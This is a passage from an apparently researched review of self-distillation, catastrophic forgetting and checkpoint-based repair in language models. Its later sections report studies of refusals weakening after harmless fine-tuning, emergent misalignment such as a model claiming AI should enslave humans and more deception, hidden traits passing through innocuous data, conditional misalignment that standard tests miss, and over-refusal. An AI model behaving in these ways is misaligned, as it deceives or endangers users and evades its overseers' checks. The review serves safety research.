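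On-policy training reduced the damage but did not prevent it. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, SDPO lowered the 2024 AIME score by a relative 40% or so, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's copy of the solution made the drop smaller. These runs used a frozen teacher. A teacher updated at a rate of 5% did worse, because teacher and student made each other more confident.

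To test whether losing the uncertainty words causes harm, Kim and colleagues penalised the same ten words during GRPO. Answers became shorter and scores fell, as with SDPO, though by less. The penalty applied even when an answer was correct, so the experiment shows that suppressing these words can hurt reasoning, but not how much of SDPO's damage comes from suppressing them.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that the same method works so well on chemistry because that dataset has only six main types of question, which a model can learn without much exploration. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, holding back some of the checks for the test. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO raised its training score quickly and made its answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, SDPO fell behind GRPO. Accuracy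 on other mathematics tests fell most when the training set was smallest, which is a clear case of over-specialisation.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found similar damage in five models built for long reasoning. The teacher saw a full reference solution, and the student trained on its own answers. Answers were capped at 4,096 tokens in training and 38,912 in testing. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems.

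| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −1% |

A control experiment suggests that the short training answers don't explain the loss. Kaur and colleagues trained the smallest model with Qwen3-8B as its teacher, under the same 4,096-token cap. The student's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 when the teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0 when the teacher also saw the solution. Switching off long reasoning during training but leaving it on in the tests also avoided the loss for Qwen3-4B, which scored 59.0.

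The damage appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because their answers were shorter. At 32,000 tokens or more, they matched the originals or did worse. Showing the teacher only the final answer reduced both the losses at high limits and the gains at low ones.

Token probabilities suggest how this happens. In one of the student's answers, the teacher with the solution gave the word "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did (a log ratio of −4.97). It also gave similar words lower probabilities than the student did in an answer that went on to reach the correct result. After training with the larger teacher that had the solution, the student used "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. Training with the same teacher but no solution barely changed the rate.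 Kaur and colleagues consider the loss of such turning points in the reasoning a plausible cause of the lower scores, but don't claim to have proved it.

The teacher may have much of its effect even without the right solution. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) replaced that solution with an unrelated problem and its solution, and concluded that self-distillation improves reasoning models mainly by changing how the teacher behaves. If so, a worked example in the prompt could make a teacher terse and confident even if it doesn't reveal the answer.

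These findings cast doubt on some of SDPO's early success in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their original model scored 32.7% on AIME, while Kaur and colleagues measured 80.4% for the same model on both years of the competition. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 14,336 tokens during training. If their tests had a similar limit, the original model probably reached it before finishing many problems, and part of SDPO's gain came from shorter answers. That would also help explain why training on science alone raised the AIME score to 55.6%, almost as much as training on mathematics.

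### Differences from the favourable experiments

None of these experiments repeats the one in which Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in sequence with little forgetting. In that experiment, the teacher was given an expert demonstration instead of the model's own solution, and the teacher's weights changed slowly. The main model did not reason at length, and the tasks did not include mathematics. These differences could explain why the model forgot so little. Researchers have tested some of them, but mostly one at a time and without measuring retention.

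The most studied factor is how quickly the teacher follows the student. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a frozen teacher was stable but less effective than a moving average of the student, while using the current student as its own teacher made training diverge. Hübotter and colleagues found a similar pattern on programming, with scores of 49.3% for a moving average updated at a 1% rate, 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 36.1% for the current student. A moving average slower than 5% might therefore have done better in Wang and colleagues' task sequence, where they tested only a frozen teacher and a 5% rate. A 5% rate does not always cause collapse, since Uemura and Suzuki used it on two tasks in sequence and preserved performance on the first. However, they also limited how far each hint could shift the teacher. In one case, the hint raised the probability of the correct step only from 0.05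 to 0.17.

The evidence on context is less complete. Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues both found that a fuller solution in the context does more damage to long reasoning. Kaur and colleagues took their solutions from a dataset, so using outside material does not by itself prevent the harm. But neither group compared expert demonstrations with the model's own solutions across a sequence of different tasks, and Kaur and colleagues say they did not test continual learning.

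Self-distillation may be safer for models that don't reason at length, but the results conflict. Kaur and colleagues found small gains for two such models on an arithmetic puzzle. But in Wang and colleagues' experiments, SDPO on mathematics lowered the AIME score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 50.0% to 35.8%. In Shenfeld and colleagues' one experiment with a long-reasoning model, self-distillation raised its medical accuracy and shortened its answers only slightly. However, that model came from the Olmo family, which lost the least in Kaur and colleagues' tests. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not check whether it became worse at long mathematical problems.

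The two task sequences overlap, which limits how much the choice of tasks can explain. Both use the same tool-use dataset and draw their science questions from the same collection. However, Wang and colleagues began with mathematics, and they tried other orders only with the 5% teacher, which damaged the model in every order.

The two groups also used different baselines, so both main claims could be true. Shenfeld and colleagues found less forgetting with self-distillation than with SFT, and Wang and colleagues found more than with GRPO. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen instruct model on three tasks in sequence, its average went from 51.6 to 71.8 with GRPO, 11.6 with SDPO and zero with SFT. That fits a ranking in which self-distillation falls between the other two, although *One Symptom, Three Levers* lists its place as an open question. To settle it, someone would have to run SDPO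 and GRPO through the same sequence at several learning rates each and compare them at equal accuracy on the new tasks.

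## Distilling from an earlier checkpoint to restore lost abilities

A developer can let a model forget during fine-tuning and repair it afterwards. The model first trains on the new material by any method. It then answers general prompts unrelated to that material, while a frozen copy of the original model scores its answers token by token. This teacher has no extra information, so it serves only to restore old behaviour.

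Each token's grade is the logarithm of the ratio between the original model's probability for it and the tuned model's. For the weather model trained on holiday brochures, the grade is −0.41 for "sunny", +1.79 for "cloudy" and +0.69 for "cold". Training makes tokens with negative grades less likely and tokens with positive grades more likely, until the two models' probabilities match and every grade is zero. The tuned model writes "cloudy" only about one time in 20, and the word's large grade affects training only when it does. Behaviour that has almost disappeared is therefore likely to return slowly.

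### The company assistant

Thinking Machines Lab tried this repair in October 2025 on an assistant that had to know the company's internal documents and still follow instructions. The researchers started from Qwen3-8B and measured knowledge of the documents with a set of questions and instruction following with IFEval. For replay, they had Qwen3-8B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction-following data, and mixed these answers with the documents.

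| Model | Company questions (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from Qwen3-8B | 41 | 83 |

Replay prevented most of the damage, but no mix kept the full IFEval score, and even training on the chat answers alone lowered it. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B protected chat ability less well than the model's own. Training with LoRA also lowered the IFEval score, and the model learned less from the documents that way.

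In the repair stage, the original Qwen3-8B graded the trained model's answers to Tulu 3 prompts, without any documents. The IFEval score recovered to within 2 points of its starting level. The score on company questions also rose from 36% to 41%, although the original model had never seen the documents. The trained model probably already held the missing facts and became better at using them in its answers. This fits the earlier evidence that a low score can reflect suppressed behaviour as well as lost knowledge.

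This was a fairly easy case, since replay had left only 6 points to recover. Thinking Machines Lab reports no result for repairing the documents-only model, which had lost 40 points. IFEval was also the only test of older abilities in the comparison, so losses in mathematics or coding could have gone unnoticed. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that a similar repair after SFT restored only part of what the model had lost.

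Restoring abilities this way can take little computation. In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, and the researchers estimate that distillation needed 50 to 100 times less computation than RL. Distilling from an earlier checkpoint avoids the search for a good way of answering, because the checkpoint already has one to copy. The researchers therefore suggest alternating between learning new material and restoring old behaviour, but they tested only one such cycle.

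### Why retraining on old answers can fail

Saving the original model's answers to general prompts and training on them with SFT would be simpler, but it can make the model worse at following instructions. Thinking Machines Lab tested this by training Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts. The model's IFEval score fell at any practical learning rate, even though the answers at the start came from the model's own distribution and so gave it nothing to learn on average.

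The researchers suggest that sampling noise may be the cause. Suppose the weather model trains on four of its own forecasts, three "sunny" and one "cloudy". SFT compares these frequencies, (0.75, 0.25, 0), with the model's probabilities, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and pushes the raw scores by +0.15, −0.05 and −0.10. Over many batches these pushes would average out if the model stayed fixed, but each one changes it. The saved answers then no longer match what the model would write, so training becomes increasingly off-policy and errors can build up over a long answer.

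With a frozen teacher, the student receives no such push while the two models agree, because any token it writes gets a grade of zero. If the student drifts away, the grades push it back toward the teacher.

The noise explanation is plausible but untested, and the source of the text may matter less than Thinking Machines Lab suggests. Training on saved answers also pulls a drifting model back on average, as a forward KL penalty does, but the noise remains even when the models agree. Comparing full distributions avoids this noise even on fixed text, as in Marek and colleagues' replay experiments. A frozen teacher's full probabilities may therefore give much of the protection without any new text from the student.

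The learning rate also matters because it scales every noisy update. In the Qwen3-32B test, the researchers used the rate they had chosen for training on the documents. When they gradually lowered the rate, the IFEval score stopped falling but did not recover before training ended.

### When the teacher erases the new skill

Distilling from a teacher that never learned the new task can also erase what the student learned. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* demonstrates this with JustRL-1.5B, a version of R1-Distill-1.5B trained on mathematics with RL. Using R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher for JustRL-1.5B on mathematics problems lowered the student's scores almost exactly to their pre-RL level.

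The company assistant kept its new knowledge, probably because the repair prompts had little to do with the documents. A developer therefore needs prompts that exercise the lost abilities but not the new ones. Such prompts are hard to find when the two sets of abilities overlap, for example when the new training is meant to change how the model reasons about everything.

A student can get worse even when its teacher has a higher benchmark score. The researchers repeated the experiment with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher. Although this model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell to about the same level as before, because it was copying the way of reasoning that the two R1-Distill models shared.

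The researchers propose two conditions for distillation to succeed. First, the teacher and student must reason in compatible ways. They measured this by counting how many tokens the two models' 16 most likely tokens at a given position had in common. In a successful run, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%, while in a failed run it barely changed. Second, the teacher must offer something the student has not already learned. Distilling from R1-Distill-7B did not improve R1-Distill-1.5B, whereas distilling from JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between that teacher and the same student, even though JustRL-1.5B is slightly weaker than the 7-billion-parameter model.

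An earlier checkpoint should usually meet both conditions for restoring lost abilities, because it is closely related to the student and the lost behaviour is, in effect, new to the student again. Heavy fine-tuning could still make the two models too different. The paper's remedy for mismatched models is a short round of SFT on the teacher's answers before distillation. Using prompts from the teacher's training also helped, but it made the student's answers less varied, so the researchers recommend mixing in other prompts.

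Teachers are less able to correct long answers. The researchers cut off students' solutions at different points and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points more accurate. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or more, it became unstable late in the run, and in the 15,000-token run that the researchers examined closely, the instability began at the ends of the answers. These tests used a teacher with better mathematical skills rather than an earlier checkpoint, but the same problem could make it harder to restore long reasoning.

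### Repair across training stages

Developers of large models face the same problem when they train for several skills in turn. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, with RL first for reasoning, then for agentic tasks such as coding and search, and finally for general quality. *GLM-5* (2026) warns that this sequence can steadily weaken earlier skills, so the training ends with a stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation.

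The final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes such a teacher as "a memory of a previous training stage". The prompts come from the teachers' RL training sets, and the student writes one answer per prompt. The log ratio between the teacher's and student's probabilities replaces the advantage in GRPO.

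The developers list the general-quality stage among those whose skills they want to recover. Since that stage came last before distillation, its final checkpoint was presumably also the starting student. As a teacher, that checkpoint would at first agree fully with the student and help preserve its current abilities, while the older teachers restored what it had lost. However, the developers' account gives no scores from before and after distillation, so it shows that a leading laboratory considers the repair worthwhile but not how much forgetting it reverses.

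### Merging specialists instead of training in sequence

Another approach avoids the damaging sequence of training stages. Developers train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, then distil these specialists into a single student. For each prompt, the specialist in that area scores the student's answer. The student learns new behaviour from the specialists, and some developers add a frozen copy of the student to preserve its behaviour in other areas.

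Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student before and after merging on 12 tests. On five of them, the best available teacher was the student itself, so these scores come closest to a test of retention. Of these, three academic scores moved by less than a point. On judged conversations, the score rose from 50.0 to 54.1 for hard prompts and fell from 90.1 to 86.2 for creative writing, so a self-teacher evidently does not prevent all change. Xiaomi combined distillation with ordinary rewards by default and did not report a run without the self-teacher, so its effect on forgetting remains unknown. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 also includes a frozen snapshot of the student to limit drift.

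Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared merging with other methods more carefully. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on instruction-following, mathematics and software engineering. The last column gives the share of the specialists' improvement that each method achieved, averaged over the three areas.

| Method | AIME 2025 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) | Share of improvement |
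|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Separate specialists | 54.8 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| RL on all three at once | 52.7 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| RL on each in turn | 48.5 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |
| SFT on specialists' answers | 51.6 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Distillation from specialists | 51.5 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

When the researchers trained the model on each skill in turn, its mathematics performance declined during the later software stage. This decline directly shows forgetting, which merging avoids by not training the skills in sequence. But every test covered one of the three trained areas, so the comparison doesn't measure changes in the model's other abilities. The best method for directly combining the specialists' weights reached 86%.

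Ma and colleagues also replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much stronger model whose initial predictions were nearly five times as far from the student's. The student's AIME 2025 score ended at 45.6, about where it had started. When the loss covered the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.9. These results support the requirement for compatible reasoning and favour teachers that share the student's starting point.

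*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem. NVIDIA merged more than ten specialists into a student over two rounds and used the student as its own teacher in areas no specialist covered. Some specialists had gone through different SFT from the student, and distillation from them worked poorly until the student had a short round of SFT on their data. On GDPval, a test of office work, the student's score rose from 28.9 to 46.7 with this extra round and to 35.3 without it. The paper states that the extra round did little damage elsewhere and that distillation repaired what damage there was, but it gives no scores to support this.

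The final student improved on all 11 tests in NVIDIA's comparison and outperformed the specialist on at least one. It closed the least of the gap to the specialist, 17%, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The specialist's advantage there came from extra training on another model's reasoning, and the developers think the student rarely wrote anything similar for the specialist to reward. These figures measure how well the student learned from its teachers, and none measures forgetting separately.

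For the later Nemotron 3.5 Super, the developers branched the specialists from the same checkpoint as the student. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that four specialists supplied 90% of the distillation mix and a "self-anchor" supplied the other 10%. In the second stage, the developers also softened the target by giving the specialist a weight of 0.2 and a frozen copy of the student a weight of 0.8. If the specialist assigns a token zero probability, the target still gives it 80% of the frozen student's probability, so the initial penalty is at most −log 0.8, or about 0.22, instead of being unlimited.

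### Abilities that no prompt covers

Merging can look successful on the trained tasks while the student loses ability elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained three copies of Qwen3-8B with RL on different sets of mathematics problems, then distilled each into a fresh copy of the original model. On tests close to the training data, the students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on average. On harder competition problems, the students scored 8.6 points below the original model and their teachers scored 11.4 points below it. Students that learned from two or three specialists at once lost 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 for models trained with RL on the same mixtures.

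These figures probably overstate the specialists' losses. Wang and colleagues counted a test as close to the training data only if all three specialists scored above 97% of the original model's level. Every test in the harder group is therefore one on which at least one specialist scored 97% or less of that level. But forgetting also appeared with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Although Qwen3-32B generally outperformed the original model on these tests, its students ended 3.0 points below the original on the harder problems.

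The teacher's ability was therefore not enough to prevent the loss when the training prompts were too narrow. A stronger teacher combined with broader training data eliminated it. Adding replay to preserve the original model's behaviour during distillation improved five of eight scores outside the training data compared with plain distillation, but left the other three no better and slightly lowered performance on the trained tasks. This is still better evidence for anchoring a model to its own earlier behaviour than the results from the large models.

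### Using the specialised model as the teacher

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, use a specialised model to teach a fresh copy of the original model, whereas the usual repair uses the original to correct the specialised model. The student thus starts with all its old abilities, and the method needs no general prompts.

The first stage trains the teacher on finance, medicine or law. Its loss has three parts: ordinary SFT, a second SFT term that gives more weight to surprising tokens, and a penalty on KL(teacher‖original). If ℓ is the original model's loss on a token, the weight is

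w = (1 − α) + α · ℓ / (average ℓ in the answer).

Suppose an answer has three tokens with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.8, which average 1.0. At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.55, 0.55 and 1.9, so the teacher's training emphasises the token that the original model predicts poorly. The KL penalty keeps the teacher from changing so much that the student can't learn to match it. In the second stage, the student generates answers to questions from the same domain and minimises forward KL from the frozen teacher.

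The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B. Each cell shows the score on the specialist task followed by the average on three general multiple-choice tests.

| Method | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.2 / 57.8 | 63.2 / 58.1 | 69.4 / 59.3 |
| SFT | 61.5 / 50.4 | 75.8 / 51.7 | 82.0 / 53.5 |
| Self-specialised teacher | 59.5 / 55.2 | 74.2 / 56.7 | 80.1 / 58.4 |

The student lost about 2 points on each specialist task but kept about 5 more points of general ability. Most of the benefit seems to come from the second stage. With a teacher trained by ordinary SFT, the finance student scored 58.0 on its task and 53.6 on the general tests, and the general score was 3.2 points above direct SFT. The extra terms in the teacher's loss added another 1.6 points. Training on the student's own text also helped, since the same distillation on fixed text scored 57.6 on the task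 and 53.8 on the general tests.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The same original model's average score on the same general tests differs by up to 1.5 points between the three experiments. Li and colleagues also selected settings using data from the specialist task, so their SFT baseline may forget more than necessary. The method took 1.7 times the computing time of SFT, so a fair comparison would include the gentler SFT that Joshi and colleagues recommend, which might use some of that extra time to reduce forgetting without a teacher.

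## Whether the pull preserves safe behaviour

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, answer honestly and keep a steady, helpful character. Most of the experiments described so far used general benchmarks that measure little of this. A method could therefore score well by preserving a model's mathematics and coding, even if the model's safe behaviour weakened.

### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

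In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers could weaken its refusals. Later work has confirmed this and shown that it can take very little training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that gave almost no unsafe answers to harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the worst-affected model answered 85.7% of such requests unsafely, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

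The fine-tuned models still represented the requests as harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues decoded the internal state at each layer as if it were the final output. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew towards the last layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals, so fine-tuning had suppressed refusal without erasing what it depends on.

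A frozen copy of the original model can still produce behaviour that the fine-tuned model has lost. But a KL penalty on task text may not protect refusals, because that text usually contains few requests the model should refuse. Li and Hoiem's frozen network had a similar gap in coverage when its only inputs were handwritten digits.

How much safety a model loses varies widely. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic training weakened refusals, as described earlier, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage from arithmetic training in two other models, though less than from training on harmful examples. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined published fine-tuned models. Most had become worse overall, but the largest average loss was in general ability, and safety did not collapse uniformly. On a test of unnecessary refusals, the Qwen models scored an average of 20.1 points lower, while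 the Llama models scored slightly higher. Fine-tuning can thus make a model too cautious as well as too compliant.

### Bad behaviour that spreads from a narrow task

Training a model on flawed examples of one task can also make it behave badly on others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. It then behaved badly on questions unrelated to coding, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it is an extreme form of over-specialisation.

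The effect does not appear in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to separate the effect from the ordinary damage of fine-tuning. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became more misaligned in both training runs. In GPT-4o, honesty declined most, with misalignment rising by 23.1 points on a test of deception and 19.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 13.4 on a general alignment test.

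Small models seem more vulnerable to other kinds of flawed data than to insecure code. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions 4% of the time after training on the code and 20% to 26% of the time after training on the advice.

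Some evidence suggests that such training disrupts a model's character as well as teaching it harmful content. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that misaligned models described themselves inconsistently and recognised their own writing at about chance level. Training them to recognise their own writing reduced the misalignment, and doing so beforehand helped to prevent it.

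### A KL penalty during training

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty could stop misalignment from spreading. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples from each flawed dataset and penalised distance from the original model on the same text, with a weight of 0.1. Another model judged the answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the training area. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for coherence.

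They compared the penalty with replay that added 5% of ordinary instruction data. The best version of replay used examples that an aligned model predicted much better than several deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, which was 0.1% for the original model on general questions.

| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: selected replay | Same area: no defence | Same area: KL penalty | Same area: selected replay |
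|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The KL penalty removed 90% to 92% of the general misalignment, and the models gave far fewer incoherent answers. But they learned the flawed task less well, which probably explains some of the protection. Selected replay did slightly better on general questions without weakening what the model learned. Randomly chosen replay worked less well on every dataset, and using the original model's own answers to the replay prompts made no consistent difference to misalignment.

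The researchers also measured how the penalty affects learning on harmless tasks. They invented an algebra exercise that gives arithmetic symbols new meanings, so the model must contradict what it already knows. Without the penalty, models reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions. With it, they scored no more than 1%, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, accuracy rose from zero to 41.6% with plain SFT and 44.6% with the penalty. The Faroese answers are extracts from a passage in the prompt, so they may require a smaller change than giving a plus sign a new meaning. On arithmetic trained with RL, the final score was 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it.

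The complete failure on the altered algebra is surprising, because by the one-token calculation a weight of 0.1 should normally leave the reference token most probable, whichever direction of KL the trainer uses. The penalty may have acted more strongly than its nominal weight suggests, as it may have in Riemer and colleagues' writing tasks. Each result for the flawed datasets and the algebra comes from a single run. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can block a large change, but gives little guidance on what weight would allow it.

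*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) addresses why the bad behaviour spreads. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, a model can become generally misaligned with a smaller change to its weights than it needs to become misaligned in one area alone, and the general solution is more stable. One plausible reason is that a narrow solution also needs a rule for when to apply the bad habit. The training data show only cases where the habit applies, so ordinary SFT does little to teach the model that rule.

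Soligo and colleagues used a KL term to discourage unnecessary change and keep the misaligned behaviour narrow, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the term. The broad solution was still easier to reach, so the penalty protected the model only while it was applied.

Stopping early is a simpler option. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the insecure-code task before they became broadly misaligned. In the seven runs that showed the effect, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the task on average, but only 75% in one run. Some trade-off remains. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset, and none improved broad alignment while matching or lowering the training loss.

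A defence can also appear to work because the test misses the remaining problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied diluting flawed data with good data, training on good answers afterwards, and using training prompts meant to contain the bad behaviour. All three could leave a model that behaved well on standard questions but was broadly misaligned in particular contexts. The study did not cover KL penalties, but its results on diluted data raise doubts about replay, including selected replay. Repair with an earlier checkpoint might have the same weakness because it also trains good behaviour on top of bad.

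### Preparing a model for later drift

A developer who releases a model's weights cannot make later users add a KL penalty. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, from February 2026, instead prepares the model before release. The method, called FRPO, modifies GRPO to look for a model whose safety would survive any later fine-tuning that stays within a set distance. If π is the model being prepared and Q is a possible fine-tuned version, the goal is to maximise over π

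the lowest average reward of any Q with KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ.

The limit ρ applies on average over prompts, so Q may change a lot on some of them. Training also includes the usual penalty on π's distance from its starting point.

Searching through every possible Q would be impractical, but the worst case has a simple mathematical form. For each prompt, FRPO maximises

−λ · log(average of exp(−r/λ)),

where r is the reward and the average runs over the model's own answers. Here λ sets how cautious the method is, with smaller values giving more weight to bad answers. As λ grows, the expression approaches the ordinary average reward and FRPO becomes GRPO.

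Suppose one model's answers all score 0.85, while 90% of a second model's answers score 1 and the other 10% score 0. The second model has the higher average, 0.90, but at λ = 0.2 the formula gives it 0.45 and the first model 0.85. Later training could raise the second model's share of bad answers from 10% to 50% by moving it just 0.51 nats, whereas the first model has no bad answers to amplify.

The researchers trained Mistral and Qwen models with either FRPO or GRPO on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then fine-tuned them on general instructions or arithmetic with no further protection. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests than the GRPO models. General tests tracked safety poorly in the arithmetic runs. The GRPO Mistral model's safety dropped sharply, while its MMLU score fell by less than a point and its IFEval score rose. The FRPO Mistral model scored within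 a point of the GRPO one on all four general tests, so it had not kept its refusals by learning less.

FRPO also protected mathematical ability. When models trained for mathematics were then trained for coding, the one prepared with GRPO fell from 73.0% to 42.3% on a mathematics test, while the best FRPO model fell from the same score to 64.5%. Both reached about 62% on coding. But FRPO only slows the damage, since refusals still declined as models moved further from their starting point, and its guarantee does not extend beyond the chosen limit.

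Distillation may be able to pass on this kind of durability. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher that had learned safe behaviour during pretraining. Students that learned from the teacher on text they wrote themselves lost less safety in later arithmetic training than students that learned from it on fixed text. The fixed-text students sometimes did worse than an ordinary safety-trained model.

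### Hidden traits in a teacher

A pull toward a teacher preserves the teacher's faults too. If the original model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, a KL penalty favours keeping that rate at 20%, even if the new training would have lowered it. Some faults may also pass to the student through text that shows no sign of them.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a teacher model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls or broad misalignment, wrote sequences of numbers. Students trained on the numbers could acquire the trait, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning in work first released in 2025. Their theory is that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its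 weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, whatever the text is about.

Self-distillation meets this condition by design. In many of the experiments, the teacher was a copy of the student with a hidden prompt, such as an instruction to love cats, so it differed from an informed teacher only in its purpose. An informed teacher could plausibly also pass on unintended effects of a useful prompt, although these experiments planted the traits deliberately.

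Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on numbers generated by a copy of the model that favoured wolves. The share of its answers that named wolves as a favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the training system prompt, but only to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA update, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

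*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports subliminal learning with all the weights trained, in a model with 160 million parameters, and also when the student learned from its own text. Shared starting weights were not necessary for the effect but strengthened it a great deal. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any untreated student did, with a median increase of 35.3 points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

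Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to misbehave and used it to teach copies of the original on harmless prompts. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model 6.7%. Students that wrote their own text and received only the teacher's scores gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time. In a similar test, removing misaligned answers before each update made no difference. Using mathematics problems as prompts limited the transfer, but the rate still reached 24.5%.

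The same experiments offer good evidence that an aligned teacher can repair a misaligned student. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, alignment returned to near its original level, whether the students trained on their own text or the teacher's. The teacher could even repair a student while scoring the harmful answers that had corrupted it. The teacher's alignment mattered more than the text, which favours using an earlier checkpoint as the teacher if the developer knows it was safe.

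Keeping a model close to its original version during training can also limit the unwanted traits it picks up from a teacher. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained five models on arithmetic solutions written by copies with a hidden preference for an animal. They added a forward KL penalty for diverging from the original model, with a weight that stayed at 1 for the first of three epochs and then fell steadily to zero. The average rise in the probability of naming the animal fell from 3.3 points to 0.9. The average gain in arithmetic fell only from 23.0 points to 22.2, though one model lost 7.3 points of its gain. The penalty worked better early in training than late, when the model had already begun to pick up the preference.

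### Repeated self-distillation and refusals

The most direct test of self-distillation's effect on safety had a worrying result. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on their own responses to 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially handled safely. The teacher was the current student with a short, harmless cue added to its prompt, and the researchers repeated the process after every update.

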